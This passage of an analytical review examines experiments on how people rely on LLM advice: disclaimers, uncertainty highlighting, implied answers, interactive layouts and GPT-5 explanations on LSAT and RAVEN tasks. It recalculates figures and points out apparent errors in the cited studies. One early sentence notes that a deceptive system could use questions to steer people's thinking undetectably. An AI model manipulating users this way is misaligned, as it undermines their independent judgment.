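The experiment therefore shows that questions can make people use good information they would otherwise have neglected, but not that questions protect people from a model's mistakes, since this model was never wrong. A model that got the Veltrin premise wrong might generate the question, "Since passing a trial secures approval, why does the argument treat it as a requirement?" A reader who tries to answer it has already accepted the mistake. Danry and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a deceptive system could use questions to influence people's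 thinking in ways that are harder to detect. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of advice for designers, presents the technique as a way to reduce over-reliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and advises testing them on the product's own users.

A fair test would include both right and wrong questions, and valid and flawed statements. Otherwise, a reader who had only become more suspicious of everything would appear to reason better.

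### A disclaimer, highlighted uncertainty and an implied answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three remedies. They recruited 400 people and analysed 397. Each participant answered two difficult five-option LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. A right answer at either stage earned a small bonus. The researchers had prepared both right and wrong advice and aimed to show each half the time.

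The control group saw a recommended option and an explanation supporting it. The other three groups saw a modified version:

- The **disclaimer** added a fixed sentence to every piece of advice, reminding readers to verify the information.
- **Uncertainty highlighting** coloured the words that the model had been less sure of as it wrote. Strong red marked words with a probability below about 37%, and pink marked those below about 61%.
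- The **implied answer** argued for an option without stating it, so that readers had to work out which one it supported.

For the Veltrin question, an implied answer might be:

> A regulator can refuse a safe drug that does not work, so a successful trial does not settle whether Veltrin is approved.

The reader then has to see that this supports option A.

Across all four groups, accuracy rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it. The researchers calculated that participants would have reached 62.1% if they had ended up with the right answer whenever their initial answer or the advice was correct. Participants gained about 10 of those possible 26 percentage points. None of the remedies significantly changed accuracy compared with the control group.

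The ceiling of 62.1% doesn't fit the other published figures. Participants' first answers matched the advice in only 12.9% of cases. If those answers were right 36% of the time and the advice 50% of the time, then one or the other must have been right in at least 73% of cases (36 + 50 − 12.9). Either the advice was right less than 40% of the time, or one of the published figures is wrong. The discrepancy affects the estimate of how much accuracy participants could have gained, but not the comparison between groups.

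### Why only the disclaimer improved the balance

To measure reliance, Bo and colleagues looked only at cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice, since only then did the participant have to choose between them. They calculated three figures:

- **Relative LLM reliance** is the share of right advice that participants switched to.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of wrong advice that they declined.
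- The **appropriate reliance ratio** is the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means that people follow advice equally often whether it is right or wrong.

Relative self-reliance is a looser measure than the recovery rate because it also counts participants who reject wrong advice but keep their own wrong answer.

| | Followed right advice | Declined wrong advice | Appropriate reliance ratio | Difference (points) | Average rate of following advice |
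|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 | 10 | 61% |
| Disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 | 27 | 58% |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.35 | 14 | 45% |
| Implied answer | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.54 | 21 | 48% |

The last two columns show discernment and overall reliance, calculated as they were above for Kim and colleagues' results. In the control group, for example, participants followed 66% of right advice and 56% of wrong advice, a difference of 10 points (discernment) and an average of 61% (overall reliance).

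All three remedies led people to decline more wrong advice. People also followed less of the right advice with highlighting and the implied answer, which offset part of the benefit, but slightly more of it with the disclaimer. As a result, only the disclaimer's ratio was significantly better than the control group's (p = 0.04). Bo and colleagues suggest that the disclaimer slowed people just enough to interrupt their habit of agreeing, without making the advice harder to use.

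This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The disclaimer was the same whether the advice was right or wrong, so it gave readers no clue about which advice to reject. They could have become more discerning only by checking more carefully, yet of the three groups given a remedy, the disclaimer group was closest to the control group in time spent on the advice. The implied answer's ratio was nearly as high as the disclaimer's (p = 0.09), and with three remedies compared, one p-value of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. Each rate in the table comes from roughly a hundred cases or fewer, on two LSAT questions, and the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio in the bean-counting task. Bo and colleagues expect people who see the same warning every day to start ignoring it.

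The ratio can be misleading. Readers who followed only 10% of right advice and 5% of wrong advice would have a ratio of 2, better than any group in the experiment, even though they ignored nearly all of the model's advice. The difference of five percentage points shows how little they distinguish right advice from wrong.

Highlighting probably did the least for discernment because a model's uncertainty about a word can be unrelated to logic. The model might give similar probabilities to "needed" and "required", which mean the same thing here, and the chosen word would turn red. If it has misread the first premise, it may write "passing is enough for approval" with high confidence, and the error would stay unmarked. Participants knew that red meant uncertain, but the researchers had not told them how the system measured uncertainty. They also rated the advice as significantly less accurate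 and less helpful than the control group did.

Across the four groups, participants' confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they had rightly done so (p = 0.02). Among those who followed the advice, only the disclaimer group gained significantly less confidence when the advice was wrong than when it was right.

Participants had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice, which itself encourages thinking. So over-reliance might be higher when people can paste the question into a chatbot straight away, as they could in Fernandes and colleagues' experiments.

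### Interactive layouts for finding errors

The remedies so far try to make people more careful. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead tried to make checking easier for people who already intend to do it. Each participant reviewed ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems, decided whether each was correct and, if not, identified the step with the error. The researchers analysed data from 125 of the 129 undergraduates who took part, leaving out four who were unusually quick or slow.

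One group read ordinary paragraphs. The other three used interactive layouts of the same reasoning, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had generated from templates. The first layout showed the text one step at a time, the second showed the steps as lines of simple code, and the third showed them as a graph, with quantities as nodes and calculations as links. All three kept the problem and a summary of its key numbers on the left, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared.

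| Layout | Judged the solution correctly | Found the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive layouts were significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. The differences in time between individual layouts were not significant.

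The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look because nine of the ten solutions contained an error. A participant who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. The interactive layouts may have made people better at telling good solutions from bad ones, or just more inclined to call a solution wrong. Each participant saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about which happened.

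Finding the wrong step is better evidence of checking, because readers can suspect an error without knowing where it is. The solutions had four to seven steps, so guessing would rarely succeed. The graph raised the success rate by 19 points, which is a real improvement, but each layout combined several changes and the experiment doesn't show which of them helped. Zhou and colleagues also report exactly the same overall test result for accuracy, error location and time, which is very unlikely to be right for all three. They report separate results for the comparisons between individual layouts.

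A graph could suit logical reasoning questions because it can show the direction of a conditional. If a model had misread the Veltrin premise, the graph would have an arrow from "passed a safety trial" to "approved", and a reader could compare that one arrow with the first sentence of the passage. The reader would still need to know which direction was right, which is harder than checking a sum. The summary panel could also mislead the reader if the same model wrote it, because the reader might then check the explanation against the same mistake.

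### Better discernment or less reliance

The evidence of better discernment is strongest for Kim and colleagues' sources and Zhou and colleagues' layouts, which gave readers something to check against. Neither experiment used LSAT questions. Turning explanations into questions is promising but has not been tested with a model that makes mistakes. The disclaimer's effect may be real, but the experiment needs repeating on more questions. Uncertainty highlighting mainly lowered reliance, much as the two-sided explanations in the 2021 experiment made people less likely to follow the model without making them significantly more accurate. The implied answer improved discernment somewhat and greatly reduced reliance.

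Whether lower reliance helps readers depends on how often the model is right. A rough calculation with Bo and colleagues' figures shows this for the implied answer. It assumes that readers get 36% of questions right alone and are equally willing to give up their first answer whether it is right or wrong.

- On 100 questions with wrong advice, readers have 36 right answers to protect. The implied answer leads them to decline the advice 19 points more often, which saves about 7 of the 36.
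- On 100 questions with right advice, readers have 64 wrong answers to correct. The implied answer leads them to follow the advice 8 points less often, which loses about 5 of the 64.

On these figures, the implied answer raises readers' accuracy only if the model is right less than about 57% of the time, and uncertainty highlighting only if it is right less than about 42% of the time. With a model that is right 95% of the time, as is typical of the recent models in Ku's LSAT tests, the implied answer would lower accuracy by four to five points and highlighting by about eight. These estimates come from small samples, and the drops in how often readers followed correct advice were not statistically significant. The estimates also treat every mistake as equally serious. Bo and colleagues note that in medicine or law, one unchecked error can do extreme damage, and there it may be worth losing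 some right answers to catch more wrong ones.

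## The 2026 experiment comparing GPT-5's explanations with the experts'

None of Bo and colleagues' remedies significantly improved accuracy, and neither did the expert-written explanations from 2021. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5's explanations greatly improved accuracy on LSAT questions. Readers who saw GPT-5's answer with its explanation scored 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer.

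### Ten questions and four groups

The researchers randomly assigned 80 university students in science and technology subjects to four groups of 20. Everyone answered ten LSAT questions with four options each and saw GPT-5's answer to every question. One group saw nothing more. Each of the other three also saw either an explanation by GPT-5, an expert explanation from the 2021 experiment, or the probability that GPT-5 gave each option.

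The researchers looked for relatively hard questions and checked GPT-5's answers in advance. They chose a set on which it got six right and four wrong, and did not alter its answers.

GPT-5 gave its answers, explanations and probabilities in response to a single prompt, which described it as an expert in LSAT questions. For each of the four options, it had to write one or two sentences on the option's content and its relation to the argument, and state its confidence. The probabilities are therefore GPT-5's written estimates, not values computed from its internal scores. GPT-5 often gave its chosen option a very high probability whether or not that option was correct, so the probabilities did little to help readers spot mistakes.

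### Where the 24 points came from

GPT-5 was right on 60% of the questions, so the formula for team accuracy becomes 0.6 × g + 0.4 × r, where g is the agreement rate and r the recovery rate. It reproduces all four accuracies:

| Shown with the answer | Agreement rate (g) | Recovery rate (r) | 0.6 × g | 0.4 × r | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 37.5 | 11.0 | 48.5% |
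| GPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 53.5 | 19.0 | 72.5% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 41.0 | 14.5 | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 33.0 | 14.0 | 47.0% |

Readers were 24 points more accurate with GPT-5's explanations than with only the answer. Of these points, 16 came from accepting more of its right answers and 8 from correcting more of its wrong ones.

Each group gave 200 answers, 120 to questions GPT-5 got right and 80 to questions it got wrong. Readers of GPT-5's explanations corrected 38 of the wrong answers and rejected 13 of the right ones, so they scored 72.5%, compared with GPT-5's 60%. Readers who saw only GPT-5's answer corrected 22 and rejected 45, so they scored 48.5%. Copying GPT-5 every time would have raised their score by 11.5 points, closing nearly half of the 24-point gap between the two groups. The other two groups also rejected more right answers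 than they corrected wrong ones.

Both rates rose, as they should with good explanations, but readers of GPT-5's explanations still failed to correct 42 of its 80 wrong answers (52.5%). The published rates don't separate readers who followed GPT-5 from those who rejected its answer and chose another wrong option, so over-reliance could have been anywhere up to 52.5%.

### Explanations of visual puzzles

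Cohen and colleagues also ran two studies with RAVEN puzzles, in which people work out the rules behind a grid of shapes and pick the missing panel from eight options. In the first, 27 people solved up to 16 puzzles each. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer and then an explanation, and could change their answer after each. The explanation was either a paragraph by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the image regions that most affected the output of DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles.

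| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Participants became significantly more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, with no gain in confidence. The explanation, shown afterwards, significantly raised their confidence (p = 0.010) without improving their accuracy (p = 0.960). After the explanation, accuracy stayed at 33.67% on questions the AI got wrong and fell from 64.81% to 62.04% on those it got right. Participants had already decided whether to accept the answer before they saw the explanation, so the explanation may have influenced them less than if it had been shown with the answer.

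The second study avoided this problem by showing the answer and any explanation together. It had 100 participants in five groups of 20, and the AI was again right on six of ten items. People scored 24.6% alone and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI, and the kinds of help did not differ significantly. Participants who saw Claude's explanations had an agreement rate of 84.2% but a recovery rate of only 16.2%, for an accuracy of 57.0%. Random guessing among eight options would give a recovery rate of 12.5%.

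Readers who saw DCNet's probabilities had the highest recovery rate, 37.5%, though the differences in recovery were not quite significant (p = 0.055). The researchers also chose the ten puzzles separately for each kind of help, to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%, so some of the differences may come from the puzzles rather than the help.

A simple rule would have scored higher than any of these groups. It accepts DCNet's answer when its top two probabilities are more than ten points apart, and otherwise keeps the person's answer. It would have scored 69.5% when applied to the answers of the group that saw probabilities. The researchers did not try it on the LSAT questions because GPT-5's probabilities were usually too extreme to be useful for deciding when to keep the person's answer.

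They argue that the contrast arises because readers must translate the explanation of a visual puzzle from sentences back into shapes and positions, which takes up working memory. An LSAT question and its explanation are both text, so readers can spend their effort checking the argument instead of reconstructing it.

This may well explain why Claude's paragraphs did so little, but the studies also used different models and prompts. The puzzle prompt asked Claude to explain only the best option in three or four lines, while GPT-5 had to comment on every option. Sharing a medium with the question may help an explanation, but it is not enough, because the expert explanations were also in words. They brought no significant gain in 2021, and in 2026 their readers scored 17 points lower than readers of GPT-5's explanations.

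### How strong the evidence on recovery is

The researchers compared the groups using the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the participants by score and produces a number, H, that grows as the groups' average ranks move apart. The paper reports H = 22.30 for both accuracy and recovery. Accuracy is scored out of ten and recovery out of four, so identical results are very unlikely, and one of them is probably a copying error.

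The reported H of 22.30 probably belongs to accuracy rather than recovery, so the overall difference in recovery may not be significant. Like the LSAT experiment, the second puzzle study compared four groups of 20 people who each saw four wrong answers. Its recovery rates differed by up to 21 points, with an H of 7.59. Recovery rates on the LSAT questions differed by up to 20 points, so an H of 22.30 for recovery would be surprisingly high. A rough calculation that treats every answer as an independent, weighted coin toss gives an H of about 25 for accuracy and 7 for recovery.

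On the same assumption, chance is unlikely to explain why GPT-5's explanations led to 16 more corrections than the answer alone, but it could explain why they led to nine more than the expert explanations. The researchers have published the participants' data, so anyone can redo the test.

The evidence on recovery also comes from only four wrong answers, a weakness that repeating the test would not remove. Each answer appeared 20 times per group, so one explanation with an obvious flaw could have produced most of the 16 extra corrections.

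The result for overall accuracy is much firmer. The difference between two groups of 20 has a margin of error of about 10 points under the coin-toss assumption. Accuracy with GPT-5's explanations was 24 points higher than with the answer alone and 17 points higher than with the expert explanations. Accuracy with the expert explanations was seven points higher than with the answer alone, which is within the margin and so does not contradict the 2021 result. The remaining question is why GPT-5's explanations did so much better than the experts'.

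### Whether the baseline explains the difference from 2021

Bansal and colleagues included the model's confidence in their baseline. Cohen and colleagues used only the answer, which is easier to beat. However, readers who saw GPT-5's probabilities scored 47.0%, slightly less than those who saw only the answer, so adding confidence to the baseline probably would not have narrowed the gap. A model whose confidence dropped when it was wrong would be a harder test for its explanations.

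Readers' performance without explanations also differed between the two experiments. In 2021, readers who saw the model's answer and confidence already beat the model, so explanations had to improve on a strong result. In 2026, readers who saw only the answer scored 11.5 points below the model and rejected more than a third of its right answers, so an explanation had more room to help simply by making them trust GPT-5 more.

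### Argument or assessment

The two kinds of text also had different purposes. The experts argued for each option, right or wrong. GPT-5 was asked to explain what each option says and how it relates to the argument, but was not asked to defend any of them. Its task was closer to Bansal and colleagues' advice that explanations should inform and not just convince.

When GPT-5 was wrong, its explanation may also have contained the misreading that led to its answer. Nobody tested whether the explanations were faithful, but GPT-5 gave them in the same replies as its answers. The experts' explanations could not show where GPT-5 had gone wrong, because the experts had never seen its reasoning.

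### One explanation or four

GPT-5 commented on all four options, but the paper doesn't make clear how many of these comments participants saw. It describes the condition as an answer with "a natural-language rationale", which suggests they saw one comment. But it also says participants saw the generated explanations unedited, which suggests they saw the whole reply.

The difference matters most when GPT-5 is wrong. Suppose it chose B on the Veltrin question and wrote:

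> (A) This describes treating a requirement for approval as a guarantee. It is close, because the first sentence makes the trial a requirement.
>
> (B) This describes treating a guarantee of approval as a requirement. It fits best, because passing a trial secures approval.
>
> (C) This concerns the reliability of trials, which the argument does not depend on.
>
> (D) This describes a generalisation, but the argument applies a rule to one drug.

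The comment on A gets the first premise right, while the comment on B reverses it. A reader who sees both can notice the conflict and go back to the passage, but one who sees only the comment on B has no such clue.

Showing all four comments could also help when GPT-5 is right. A reader who prefers B and sees only a good argument for A may still think B is just as good. That reader can learn what is wrong with B from a comment on it. Showing all four would therefore plausibly explain the rise in both rates.

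Earlier evidence on showing alternatives is less encouraging. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had people judge factual claims, with 16 participants per group. One group read ChatGPT's verdict and explanation. Another read two ChatGPT texts side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

When the single explanation was wrong, readers of that explanation were right 35% of the time, compared with 56% for those who saw both sides. When it was right, their accuracy was 87%, compared with 73% with both sides. For a model that is right 60% of the time, as GPT-5 was on the LSAT questions, the two effects would cancel out:

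- loss when the model is right: 0.6 × 14 = 8.4 points
- gain when the model is wrong: 0.4 × 21 = 8.4 points

Showing both sides thus made readers less likely to accept the model's view, whether it was right or wrong. But those readers did not see the model's verdict, and ChatGPT had argued for each side on request. The LSAT readers saw GPT-5's answer, and its comments assessed the options and could point out why one failed. Si and colleagues also found that when readers overcame a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself, which fits the Veltrin example.

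Some evidence suggests that people learn from seeing an answer compared with the one they would have preferred. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, where 628 people had to recommend exercises. Explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with the one a person would probably make improved people's own skill at the task more than one-sided explanations did, without reducing the accuracy of their decisions.

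If LSAT readers saw only GPT-5's comment on its chosen answer, both groups read at most two sentences about one option, so the difference in results would have to come from the sentences themselves, not the number of options covered. Readers rated GPT-5's text 4.40 out of 5 for clarity, compared with 3.70 for the experts'. But clear writing should also make a bad argument more convincing, so this large gap in clarity explains the higher agreement rate better than the higher recovery rate.

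### The readers and GPT-5's mistakes

No group answered the LSAT questions without help, so the study cannot establish complementary performance, although it is likely. Readers who had GPT-5's answer scored only 48.5%, so unaided readers would have reached 72.5% only if seeing the answer had lowered scores by 24 points. The science and technology students who took part may be better than most people at checking a chain of reasoning. This would not favour one group over another, but other readers might gain less from the same explanations.

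GPT-5's mistakes are unusual too. Ku found that it missed one of the 50 logical reasoning questions on the April 2025 LSAT with its thinking phase on, and four with it off. The expert explanations cover only the 20 questions of the 2021 experiment, so Cohen and colleagues' ten presumably come from those, and GPT-5 must have missed at least four of the 20. Four or more mistakes in 20 would happen less than 0.1% of the time at the 2% error rate Ku found with thinking on, and about 7% of the time at the 8% rate with thinking off.

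GPT-5 may have done little thinking before it replied to the researchers' prompt. If so, its mistakes might have been careless and easier for a reader to catch than those that remain after long reasoning.

The 60% accuracy also makes readers look more useful than they would be with GPT-5 at its best. If the agreement rate stayed at 89.2% and the recovery rate at 47.5%, readers would improve on the model only if its accuracy were below about 81%. With a model that is right 98% of the time, they would score 88%, because they would reject many right answers and have few wrong ones to correct. Readers would probably learn to trust such a model more, which would raise the agreement rate and might lower the recovery rate.

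### Separating the writer from the number of options

An experiment could independently vary who writes the text (GPT-5 or experts) and what it covers (GPT-5's answer or all four options). All four groups would see the same questions and answers. If the number of options covered matters, both groups with four comments should do better. If the writer matters, both groups with GPT-5's text should do better. The single explanations would have to be as long as the four comments together, or the extra words could account for the difference. An unassisted group and a group shown the answer and a confidence level would provide the missing baselines.

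Suitable expert comments are harder to get. An expert who knows the right option and comments candidly on all four will reveal it, even when GPT-5 has chosen another. If the expert were asked to support GPT-5's mistake, the argument would be written on request rather than from belief, as in 2021. It would be fairer to use strong test takers who answer the questions and write their comments before seeing the answer key. The researchers could then use comments by people who chose the same wrong option as GPT-5.

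The experiment would also need many more than four of GPT-5's mistakes. With its thinking phase off, GPT-5 missed about 30 of Ku's older logical reasoning questions, enough to give each participant a different selection. The analysis could then estimate how much the result depends on particular questions.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) offers a precedent for changing only the form of help. Its 290 participants judged whether a theme was present and picked out the words that supported it. Some had no AI, some had a recommendation, and others had a recommendation with an explanation or with a way to explore alternatives. The study measured how well people told cases apart (sensitivity) separately from how readily they said yes (the criterion). For LSAT readers, H could be the share of right answers they follow and F the share of wrong ones:

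sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Here Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. Suppose readers follow 89% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones with one explanation, and 95% and 57% with another. Sensitivity is about 1.5 in both cases, but the criterion falls from −0.49 to −0.91. The second explanation would make readers more willing to agree but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.
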